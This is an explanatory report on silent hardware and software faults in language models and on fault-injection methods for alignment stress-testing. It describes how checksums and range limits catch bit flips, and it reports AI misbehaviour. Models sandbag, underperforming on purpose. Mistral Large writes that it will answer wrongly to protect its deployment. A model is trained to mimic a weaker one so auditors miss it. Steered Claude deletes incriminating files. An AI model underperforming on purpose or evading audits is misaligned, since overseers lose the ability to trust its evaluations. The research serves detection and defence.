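The normal score favours pleasant text. Reversing only the total score favours gibberish, because it also reverses the penalty for unnatural text. Reversing the penalty itself as well cancels this and restores its usual effect, so offensive text in natural language scores highest.

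OpenAI had told its labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested that labellers should be able to stop a training run, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line.

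This was a software bug, not a random hardware fault, and its effect was coherent because training repeatedly adjusted the weights towards the reversed objective. A bit flip in a finished model changes one number, and no process then adjusts the others towards a new objective. A finished chat model also has no single stored number whose sign decides whether it helps or harms people. Even during training, a sign reversed for one step would cause only one bad adjustment, which later steps would tend to undo. The error would have to persist to have an effect like that of OpenAI's bug.

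### Designs that a small error cannot turn against people

Two years before OpenAI described its bug, *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explained how one flipped sign could reverse the goal of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad human-level abilities or better. If engineers built an AGI to maximize an exact formula $V$ for everything people value, flipping the sign would make it maximize $-V$ and seek out whatever people consider worst. Yudkowsky calls an outcome worse than everyone's quick death a "hyperexistential" risk. A cosmic ray could cause such an outcome by flipping the sign, if the design let a single-bit error have such large effects.

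One apparent fix for a reversed sign is to add a decoy term, $W$, to the machine's utility function, $V$. The machine would maximize $U = V + W$, where $W$ gives its lowest score to the appearance of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it. If $V$ ranges from −100 to 100 and the paper scores −1,000, a machine with its sign reversed would gain far more by printing the paper than by making people suffer. It would fill the universe with paper, which would be a catastrophe, but no worse than extinction.

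Yudkowsky argues that this would fail. An intelligent machine might realize that the paper would probably never appear unless someone exploited $W$ or an error reversed $W$. The machine would then have a reason to leave $W$ out of any successor it built, which would remove the protection. A modified decoy could use a harmless event that would happen anyway, with a penalty small enough that the machine would make little effort to prevent it.

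Yudkowsky would prefer to leave the dangerous information out. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. It would not contain a full description of human values, and in particular would lack the parts that distinguish death from fates worse than death. Human labellers could mark both as "bad". An error could still make such a machine lethal, and Yudkowsky accepts that anything powerful enough to save the world is close to something that could destroy it. But reversing the machine's objective would not direct it towards the worst outcomes, because it would contain no information identifying them.

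Readers of the Arbital version raised two objections. One is that a machine that cannot tell death from something worse will choose badly when those are the only options, such as when a severely ill person begs to die. The other is that a machine can hardly learn what people value without learning what they dislike. To learn that someone values being free of pain, it has to compare that state with being in pain. Yudkowsky's advice to avoid general learning of human values in early systems partly answers the second objection, but makes the machine less capable and less discerning.

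The forum discussion *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* connects this argument with OpenAI's GPT-2 bug, which the original poster took as evidence that such disasters might not be vanishingly unlikely. One participant replied that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would probably fail to learn anything, or would misbehave while still weak enough to switch off. Their personal guess was that the chance of it killing everyone before anyone noticed was under one in a million. Another participant thought even that risk was too high, given that a major AI company had already made the mistake once. The participant who made the guess thought a sign error could be dangerous if engineers inserted an explicit goal into an already highly capable system, but doubted that anyone would build AGI that way.

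## Can a silently altered model be detected?

A fault that leaves a model's text fluent is much harder to notice than one that makes it repeat a single token until it reaches its output limit. Operators can look for such subtle faults by monitoring the model's answers or checking its internal values.

### Changed answers and harmed answers

A fault can change an answer without making it wrong. In an example from *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model reads a passage about schools in Victoria and is asked how many full-time teachers work there. After one injected fault, the model worded its answer differently but still gave the right number, 63,519. After another, it answered 1,548, the number of public schools.

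Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, measured how often answers changed by a fault went from right to wrong. As in their earlier study, they flipped one bit in a part of the KV cache that many requests share. Every request to the model, Qwen3-8B, began with the same 96 tokens, which included an instruction to decline requests for medical advice. They picked 30 random positions in the cached values for these tokens and flipped either the top mantissa bit or the sign bit at each. They chose these bits because flipping them had not produced gibberish before.

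They then compared the model's answers before and after the flip on programming problems, trivia, difficult multiple-choice questions and requests for medical advice. This gave 188,340 trials, each pairing one flip with one question the intact model had answered correctly. Repeated runs without a flip gave identical outputs, so the flips caused all the differences. The table shows the results for the mantissa bit.

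| Task | Changed, per 10,000 right answers | Harmed, per 10,000 right answers | Harmful share of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 1,300 | 29 | 2.3% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 53 | 31 | 59% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 6,400 | 380 | 6.0% |

The sign bit gave almost the same figures. The harmful share is probably low for programming because many programs can solve the same problem, whereas a trivia answer is a few words long, so few changes to it are harmless. The trivia figure is somewhat too high because the automatic marking rejected some acceptable answers, such as "Tamar River" where the reference answer was "Tamar". When the researchers read the answers themselves, they put the share at 47 percent.

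A flip harmed about 12 times as many multiple-choice answers as trivia answers, because trivia answers rarely changed. A task with a high harmful share therefore doesn't necessarily suffer the most harm.

### Which answers a flip harms

Yamamoto and Matsuura also asked the intact model each question 16 times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and called a question fragile if any answer was wrong. Only 11 percent of the trivia questions were fragile, but they accounted for all 204 harmed trivia answers. In the multiple-choice test, about half the questions were fragile, and they accounted for 627 of the 659 harmed answers.

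The answer margin, by contrast, mostly predicted which answers would change. On subjects where the model performs well, an answer that changes partway through usually still ends up right.

The requests for medical advice produced the most worrying result. In 11 of the 30 mantissa flips, the model began with the required refusal but then made a medical claim. In one case it linked a stiff neck to the user's pillow or sleeping position, and in another it said redness can be a sign of an infection that needs treatment.

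However, these 11 flips produced only 12 such answers in 2,670 trials, and all 12 were responses to the same two requests. The intact model also sometimes broke the rule on both requests, at least according to the automatic scoring. The flips seem to have changed the outcome in borderline cases rather than removed the model's tendency to refuse. The study covers one model and one set of instructions, so the rate could be quite different for others.

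### Why watching the answers is a weak check

A simple filter can catch gibberish, but a faulty model's wrong answers usually look like the ordinary mistakes that people and undamaged models make. Yang's *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models* gives the example of a model asked for the weight of a bag with 25 chocolate bars and 80 candied apples. After a fault, the model writes "5 bars" instead of 25, does the rest of the arithmetic correctly and answers 1,800 grams instead of 2,600.

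In Yamamoto and Matsuura's tests, the harmed answers to the programming, trivia and medical requests all kept the required format. A format check would have caught only the 303 harmed multiple-choice answers that lacked a closing tag, a little under half of the total for that task. Repeating a question and comparing the answers doesn't help much either, because most of the harmed answers are to questions that the intact model also answers inconsistently.

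Detecting a fault by tracking the error rate requires a very large number of marked answers. Suppose a model normally gets 20 percent of trivia questions wrong. A flip that spoils 0.31 percent of its right answers raises the error rate to about 20.25 percent. To distinguish this rise from chance, an operator would need to mark about 200,000 answers from before the fault and another 200,000 from after it. The flip would probably also turn some wrong answers right, which would make the rise smaller.

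Comparing answers word for word with earlier ones is more sensitive but raises false alarms. Changing only which requests the software processed together altered 11 percent of the programming answers without making any of them wrong.

### Checksums on stored numbers

Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore recommend checking the cache itself. In their earlier study, they added a check based on SHA-256, a standard function that turns any amount of data into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. When vLLM finishes a block of the cache, the check stores the block's fingerprint, then computes it again each time a new request reuses the block. If the two fingerprints differ, vLLM discards the block and recomputes it from the prompt.

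The check caught all 120 flips in the test and raised no false alarms. A fingerprint detects practically any number of flips, whereas an error-correcting code repairs or reports only a few in each small group of bits. The check didn't measurably slow the model in a test that ran one request at a time on a computer whose main processor and GPU share memory. On most servers, each check would take longer because it would have to copy about 2.25 megabytes per block from the GPU to the main processor.

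A flip that happens after the check but before the GPU reads the block still gets through, but the next check catches it, which limits the harm to one batch of requests. Without a check, a wrong number can affect requests for as long as the block stays in use. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from one large provider in which requests reused blocks of standing instructions for up to 1,200 minutes. The fingerprint also can't catch a calculation error that corrupted the block before the software took the fingerprint, because the wrong numbers will match it every time.

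The same method works for weights. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski, 2025) proposes computing the fingerprints on the GPU so that checks can keep pace with models larger than 100 gigabytes. *SILK* (2026) points out that data can still change between loading and use, so checking the weights only when the model loads is not enough.

### Checksums on matrix products

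Fingerprints protect numbers in storage. To check a calculation, software can use a property of matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies a table of activations by a table of weights:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of the activation table add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by the weights gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The columns of the result should have the same sums, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a fault turns the 22 into 30, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, an error of 8. A similar check on the rows shows that the error is in the first row, so the software can subtract 8 from the 30 to restore the 22.

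Some errors pass this check. If one number in a column is 8 too high and another is 8 too low, the column's sum doesn't change, although the row check would still catch them. A more serious problem is a weight that was already wrong before the multiplication. If a bit flip turns the weight 8 (binary 1000) into 0, the second column of the result becomes 6 and 18, which add up to 24. The column check also uses the wrong weight, so its predicted sum is 4 × 6 + 6 × 0 = 24, which matches. The row check would catch the error if the software had added up the weights before the flip and stored the sums.

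Rounding also limits the method, because the two sums rarely match exactly in floating-point arithmetic and the check has to allow some difference. *V-ABFT* (2026) presents a method that sets this allowance more tightly than an earlier one, but in BF16 it is still 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error, and faults smaller than the allowance can pass unnoticed. Checking the result before the GPU rounds it to 16 bits makes it possible to detect faults about 1,000 times smaller.

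Integer sums have no rounding error, so they can be checked for an exact match. One scheme for quantized models, used as a baseline in *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), stores only the remainder after dividing a sum by 239, so it misses any errors that add up to a multiple of 239.

Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, tested a cheaper check. Each number in the result comes from one row of activations, $a$, and one column of weights, $b$, and it can never be larger than the product of their lengths:

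$$|a \cdot b| \le \lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert.$$

Here the length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. To save memory, the method uses one limit for the whole table, the length of the longest row times the length of the longest column. In the example above, the longest row is (3, 4), with length 5, and the longest column is (6, 8), with length 10, so the limit is 50. The check would miss the change from 22 to 30 but catch a jump to $10^{38}$.

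In four ordinary language models, this crude limit had 99 percent of the checksums' ability to detect faults. It slowed the models by less than 5 percent, compared with 6 to 13 percent for checksums. Neither method raised a false alarm. They probably performed similarly because both are weak at detecting small errors, and both caught mainly flips in the exponent bits. In the router of a mixture-of-experts model, where a small error can change the choice of expert, the limit had only 55 percent of the checksums' detection ability.

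Some undetected errors also entered the KV cache, and later steps reused them. Fewer faults changed the output when Altenbernd and colleagues turned the cache off. Neither method rechecks numbers once they are in the cache.

Recalculating after every detected error wastes computation if most errors are harmless. Xie and colleagues therefore designed a checksum circuit that measures the size and number of the errors and triggers a recalculation only when they are likely to hurt performance. At low voltage, it cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and used up to 35.83 percent less energy than earlier methods. But they defined harmless errors by test scores and perplexity, and a model's refusals can change while its perplexity stays almost the same.

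### Limits on activation values

Another approach is to limit the damage without identifying the fault. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which does this for image networks. Ranger records the largest and smallest activations in selected layers while the network processes a fifth of its training data. Later, it replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit.

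In one example, a fault changed a driving network's steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees. With Ranger, the angle was 156.91 degrees, slightly wrong but close enough to steer the car. Across six image classifiers, 14.92 percent of faults changed a correct answer without Ranger, compared with 0.44 percent with it. Ranger added only 0.53 percent more arithmetic on average and did not lower accuracy when there was no fault.

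Ranger is harder to use with language models because the original training data may be unavailable, and measuring the limits took up to 217.5 hours on one GPU. Limits measured on a different dataset can also cut off normal values. In one test without any faults, such limits made 1.09 to 1.81 percent of a model's correct answers wrong.

Sun and colleagues designed FT2 to avoid this preparation. It records the range of activations while the model produces its first token, doubles the limits of that range, and applies them to all later tokens. One token is too small a sample, so without the doubling, the limits also cut off normal values, and the protected model made more errors under faults than the unprotected one. FT2 also replaces NaN with zero. To save time, it skips layers whose output passes through a scaling step or activation function before the next matrix multiplication, because those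 steps can shrink a huge value.

Suppose a layer's activations range from −2 to 6 during the first token, so FT2 sets the limits at −4 and 12. Flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 number can turn 0.0167 into about 1,096, which FT2 reduces to 12. If a fault turns 1 into 9, FT2 does not correct the 9, because it is within the limits.

In more than 11 million injections across seven models, FT2 reduced silent data corruption by 92.92 percent on average and added 3.42 percent to the running time. The injected faults were single and double bit flips in activations, on the assumption that ECC protects the memory. If a weight were already wrong when the model produced its first token, FT2 could record the resulting huge activations as normal and set its limits too high.

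FT2 also has no limits to apply while the model generates the first token. Sun and colleagues consider this a small risk because that token took less than 9 percent of the running time in their tests and is often an unimportant word. But on a multiple-choice test, the first token may be the whole answer, and LLMFI found that activation faults do the most damage there.

### Comparing the model with a clean copy

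An operator can also test the model against a record of how it behaved when intact. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a fixed test text, compares the numbers in its final layer with stored ones, and raises an alarm if any differ. With a test text of 200 tokens, the method caught between 91.1 and 99.8 percent of random single flips in the weights, depending on the model, and slowed the models by 1 to 7.7 percent. With a single token it caught fewer than half, because many flips left no difference after rounding.

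After an alarm, LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a stored reference to find the faulty layer, then searches that layer's columns and rows for the faulty weight. It treats the weights' bits as whole numbers, which avoids rounding, and solves linear equations to recover the original value exactly. The reference data use 1.9 to 5 percent as much memory as the model, and the repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

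Most of the flips that LM-Fix misses are in the lowest bits. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe because they barely changed perplexity. That is probably right for most of them, but a small change in perplexity doesn't guarantee that every answer stays the same. In the earlier study by Yamamoto and Matsuura, flipping even the lowest mantissa bit of a cached value changed about 20 percent of responses. LM-Fix also can't detect a calculation error that ends before the test begins, or a wrong number in a part of the KV cache that the test doesn't use.

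*BitFlipScope* describes two ways to find a fault once an operator suspects one. In one, which needs a clean copy of the model, the operator runs the clean and suspect models on the same inputs and compares their activations block by block. The similarity drops sharply at the faulty block. The method then finds the faulty layer within that block, uses fingerprints to find the table of weights that differs, and compares only that table number by number. In one example, this took 16.8 million comparisons instead of 1.88 billion. Restoring the table from the clean copy fully repaired the model in every test.

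The method doesn't need a clean copy of the model. It makes each block's contribution slightly stronger or weaker and measures the change in the loss. Strengthening a damaged block raises the loss sharply, while weakening it lowers the loss. The operator can then switch that block off. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, a flip cut accuracy on MMLU from 61 to 3.2 percent, and switching off the faulty block raised it to 51 percent. Accuracy remained 10 points below the original because the model was running without that block.

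The researchers tested both methods on flips they had selected for their large effects. A silent fault that leaves the loss almost unchanged would be much harder to find without a clean copy.

### Checks during training

A model in training has no fixed clean copy to compare against, because its weights change at every step. *SpareTrain* instead performs every operation twice and compares the results. It keeps the overhead to between 3 and 14 percent by using idle GPU time and calculations that training repeats anyway. This detects one-off errors well, but it misses an error that the same defective circuit makes identically both times.

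*TrainSDC* (2026) checks only selected calculations. In two small models, it detected 41 to 43 percent of faults that corrupted ten numbers and 78 to 86 percent of those that corrupted 100,000, with one false alarm in 1,628 training steps. After an alarm, the system can discard the latest training step and calculate it again, which *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* found effective.

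### Changes made on purpose

These checks detect departures from a reference, so they can't show whether an intended change, such as quantization, has affected the model's behaviour. Whoever quantizes a model computes a new fingerprint for the copy, and the copy will match it even if it refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original. Comparing the copy's weights with the original's doesn't help either, because they differ in almost every layer whether or not the behaviour has changed.

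## Which fault-injection methods have been used to stress-test alignment?

Alignment stress-testing means trying to show that a model's apparent good behaviour does not hold. Researchers have done this by disturbing models and looking for behaviour that the intact model does not show. The published tests adapt fault injection, using random noise, suppressed activations and rounding instead of hardware faults such as bit flips or stuck bits.

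### Noise and hidden abilities

Developers and governments test models for dangerous abilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Deliberately underperforming on such a test is called sandbagging. A developer might have a model sandbag to avoid restrictions, or a model might do it without being told to.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested for sandbagging by adding random noise to a model's weights. An honest model already does about as well as it can, so noise should rarely improve its score by much. A sandbagging model is able to do better, but something in it suppresses that ability. If the noise disrupts the suppression before it ruins the ability, the score rises. With more noise, the score falls again as the model breaks down.

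The researchers tested three kinds of sandbagging. Some models had instructions to answer incorrectly. Others were "password-locked", meaning trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. In the third case, Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, had instructions to do its best on mathematics problems but then read a developer's note saying that a model that did too well would not be deployed.

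In each trial, the researchers raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 0.01 in 100 steps and tested the model at every step. They usually ran five trials with different random noise and calculated

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b},$$

where $b$ is the score without noise and $m$ is the best score at any noise level. A model that goes from 40 to 60 percent has a ratio of 1.5. The table shows some of the results. "Honest" means the same model with a normal prompt, with the password, or with a note that penalized poor performance instead.

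| Model and test | Cause of sandbagging | Honest | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K mathematics | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K mathematics | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

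The sandbagging version had the higher ratio in every comparison. A small decision-tree classifier given only the ratio distinguished the two versions with 96.2 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. A simpler linear classifier reached 86.7 percent.

The multiple-choice ratios can be misleading because a model that tries to answer wrongly can score well below the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions. If it scores 10 percent, noise that merely makes it choose at random will raise its score to 25 percent, giving a ratio of 2.5 that is not evidence of hidden knowledge. The GSM8K results are better evidence because random guessing almost never produces the right answer to a written mathematics problem.

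Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to underperform. It solved 20 of 30 problems without noise, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30. If the model had an independent two-thirds chance of solving each problem, it would get a perfect score about once in 190,000 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation even after hundreds of tries. Without noise, the model often wrote that it would give a wrong answer to protect its deployment, while the two perfect versions never mentioned the note. The noise may have made the model overlook the note rather than abandon a plan, but either way it was able to solve the problems. This result comes from one model in one artificial setting, and Tice and colleagues warn that harder tasks may rely on more fragile abilities, which noise could destroy before it reveals them.

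### When the models were built to escape detection

The method did much worse in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. One team trained five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password. A second team had to find those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them.

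The researchers tried noise only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was underperforming and 1.038 on tasks where it was not. The difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.018$), but the two groups overlapped heavily, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed and those spreads are standard deviations, a task from the first group would have a higher ratio than a task from the second about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

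No fixed cutoff would work across both studies. In the tests by Tice and colleagues, the honest version of Llama 3 8B had a ratio of 1.14 on GSM8K, which is higher than the average for the sandbagging models in the auditing game.

Taylor and colleagues found that noise typically doubled the scores of models that had only been instructed to sandbag. Noise may disrupt an instruction in the prompt more easily than a habit trained into the weights. That can't be the full explanation, because the earlier password-locked models had ratios of 3.12 and 5.00. The models in the game were about ten times as large, and their makers were trying to defeat detection. They trained one of them to copy a weaker model's probabilities for each possible next token, so its mistakes looked like those of a less able model. The study did not test which of these differences mattered.

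Training on a single correct example worked better than noise, restoring full performance on every task where a model had been sandbagging. However, it sometimes improved the honest models too, so it is more useful for removing underperformance than for proving that the underperformance was deliberate. Testing with noise also takes a lot of compute on long tasks, because the tester has to repeat each task at many noise levels.

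Reading a model's outputs is no substitute for fault injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that the company's monitoring found no sandbagging. This is only mildly reassuring, because reading transcripts in the auditing game failed to expose the model that imitated a weaker one.

### Suppressing the signs that a model recognizes a test

A model might also behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition sometimes appears in the model's answers, but the model can also represent it internally without mentioning it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to suppress these internal representations to see whether behaviour gets worse. It publishes the results in system cards, the reports developers release with new models.

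The first step is to find a direction in the activations that stands for the idea. One way is to give the model two nearly identical prompts, such as a statement that the following scenario is fictional and a statement that it is real, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The difference is a list of numbers, or vector, $v$. Another way uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into thousands of patterns, called features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. The researchers then subtract some of the vector from the model's activations $a$ at every token:

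$$a' = a - \alpha v.$$

The strength $\alpha$ matters a great deal, because a weak change does nothing and a strong one produces gibberish.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the test in most detail. The researchers used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. The unaltered model never misbehaved, but it said that it seemed to be in a test in over 80 percent of the scenarios. The researchers then suppressed 14 vectors one at a time: ten features and four vectors derived from pairs of prompts. Each suppression reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Most suppressions led to misbehaviour in 0 to 5 percent of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8 to 9 percent. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 percent without any suppression.

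Anthropic also suppressed ten randomly chosen features to check whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, and none led to misbehaviour. The comparison is fair for the ten test-related features, which were the same size as the random ones, but weaker for the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not scale those to a common size.

The effect depended heavily on the scenario. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases, too few to rule out chance. In a set about financial crime, it stayed at zero. A version of the model from earlier in training was more sensitive and in some cases misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on recognizing tests, but that training also improved its behaviour in other ways.

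Two later system cards report similar experiments. In Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), only one vector clearly raised misbehaviour in long automated conversations, and the random vectors had much smaller effects. The model mostly became more willing to help people with harmful requests. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

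For the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), Anthropic made the random vectors from pairs of ordinary sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Suppressing the test-related vectors again made the model somewhat more cooperative with misuse, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic ran this test on an early version of the model, so the released version may differ. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card (2026) reports that this model mentions being tested much more often than earlier ones, but that this has so far had only modest effects on its behaviour.

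Suppression also leaves some of the model's recognition of a test in place. In the blackmail scenarios, Opus 4.6 almost stopped mentioning that it might be in a test, but a tool that translates activations into words still found signs of the idea in a fairly high share of transcripts. So these experiments can't show how the model would behave with no suspicion at all, and they may understate how much its behavior would change.

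Researchers outside the company found a related effect in reasoning models. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), strengthening or weakening a model's internal signs that it was being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests.

### Reading a warning before the model answers

In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) asked whether quantization weakens a model's internal recognition of danger, even if its answers look the same. They examined the model at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. At each layer, they used the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the activations would make the model more likely to write later. They then counted how many of the top 100 words appeared in a fixed list of safety-related words, such as words about refusal, risk or illegality.

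They did this for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that contain alarming words. The main score is the probability that a random harmful request produces more safety words than a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 means the count separates the two kinds of request no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. A second score is the probability that the harmful request produces more words related to compliance. Separately, the models answered the harmful requests, and an automatic grader judged the replies.

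The table compares 16-bit models with their 4-bit copies. Two of the six models are altered versions of Qwen3-4B. SafeRL has extra safety training, and the "abliterated" version has been modified to remove the direction in the activations that produces refusals.

| Model | Safety score | Compliance score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.66 → 0.68 | 2.2% → 2.2% |
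| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.60 → 0.64 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 0.976 → 0.979 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 34.5% → 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B abliterated | 0.593 → 0.679 | 0.84 → 0.85 | 90.4% → 87.5% |

Rounding to 8 bits changed the safety score by about 0.01 at most. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the score noticeably only in the smallest model. It raised the score in the abliterated model, possibly because it partly undid the precise edit that had removed the refusals. The compliance score rose by 0.04 to 0.05 in the three ordinary Qwen models. Prosvirnin and colleagues call growing compliance on dangerous prompts the main vulnerability of quantized models.

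The models' behaviour doesn't support that conclusion, since harmful answers did not become more common at 4 bits in any of the six. The compliance score is also hard to interpret. Gemma's is well above 0.5 even though it refuses 95.8 percent of the harmful requests, probably because polite refusals use some of the same words. The internal shift could still be an early warning of failures on harder prompts, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't include random changes of the same size, so its results don't show whether the pattern of the rounding errors mattered.

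The protocol is more convincing as a way to distinguish between kinds of failure. The abliterated model answers harmful requests and shows little internal sign of danger. Qwen3-1.7B gives harmful answers to a fifth of the requests despite a high safety score, so it seems to detect danger but sometimes fail to act on it. SafeRL looks similar, but its 34.5 percent rate of harmful answers is doubtful. It tends to respond that a request is illegal and then offer a safe alternative, which the grader may have mistaken for harmful help.

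### Does the damage create the behaviour?

A critic could say that these tests reveal nothing about the intact model, because the damage itself creates the bad behaviour. One of Anthropic's examples partly supports this objection. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files, it deleted them after the suppression, without the written reasoning that usually comes with such an action. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that the suppression may have made its reasoning worse.

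Random vectors of the same size did not make the model misbehave, which is good evidence that the direction of the change matters, not only its size. It is weaker evidence that the model misbehaved because it failed to recognize a test, since a vector that represents "this is a test" might also represent something about ethics. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule this out, but considers it unlikely because the prompts used to create the vectors never mention good or bad behaviour.

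The objection is much weaker for hidden abilities. Random noise is very unlikely to give a model the skill to solve ten more mathematics problems, so a large rise in its score almost certainly comes from an ability it already had. But noise can cause new misbehaviour, such as an agent deleting a file because it has stopped considering the consequences, even if it would not have done so when intact.

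Even a perfect control would not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Anthropic looked for internal signs of test recognition in about 2,700 turns of real programming work by Claude Mythos Preview and found them in seven. The model rarely seems to think it is being tested during such work, so its behaviour there is direct evidence of how it acts when it doesn't suspect a test. But programming sessions seldom contain the temptations found in the artificial scenarios.

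### What carries over from hardware testing

All of these studies compare each disturbed model with its undisturbed version, and this method carries over well. In tests for sandbagging, though, the undisturbed model is itself under suspicion, so an honest version of the same model is a more useful baseline. The researchers in the auditing game had one because they knew the password, but an outside tester normally wouldn't. Tice and colleagues argue that the score rises enough to make an honest baseline unnecessary. Results from the auditing game suggest otherwise, since honest performance also rose with noise, on average by more than a third as much as sandbagging performance did.

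Size-matched controls matter at least as much here as in Kaya's tests of quantized models, but changes of equal size can cause different amounts of disruption. In the Sonnet 4.5 test, the random features also made the model mention a test less often, but the chosen features had a larger effect. Kaya cites a study in which random noise overturned fewer refusals than real 4-bit rounding did. A random control can therefore rule out the idea that any change of a given size has the same effect, but it can't show exactly what the chosen change disrupted.

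Dose-response curves also apply to alignment tests. The noise test depends on one, because its signal is a score that rises with the dose before it falls. However, taking the best of several hundred results will push the ratio above 1 by luck alone. In the suppression tests, Anthropic used one strength per experiment, strong but low enough to keep the text coherent. The published results therefore don't show whether misbehaviour grows steadily with the dose or appears only when the model is close to breaking down.

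Tests must also separate a general collapse from a coherent change in behaviour. Anthropic excluded garbled replies and gave Opus 4.6 two sets of biology questions during the suppression. The scores didn't change significantly, which suggests that the model's abilities were intact, and they showed no sign of sandbagging. A consistent pattern in the errors is not enough to show a hidden preference, because Wang and Bagci found that damaged models lean towards familiar answers. On questions about capital cities, the most common of the wrong options attracted 48 to 62 percent of the errors, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

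In hardware, uniform random sampling can estimate failure rates in real use because random bit flips can stand in for particle strikes. It can't do this in alignment tests, because no physical process determines which noise or direction a tester uses. If 5 percent of noise samples expose a hidden ability, that figure depends on the noise and on how the model stores the ability, and isn't the probability of any event in real use. A long run without a failure is also less reassuring than for hardware, because someone can train a model so that its defects escape the test.

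Coverage figures for hardware protection measure the share of corrupted numbers that a check detects or repairs. They don't apply to a model that learned to sandbag during training, because every weight has exactly the value that training gave it and such a check would find no corruption.
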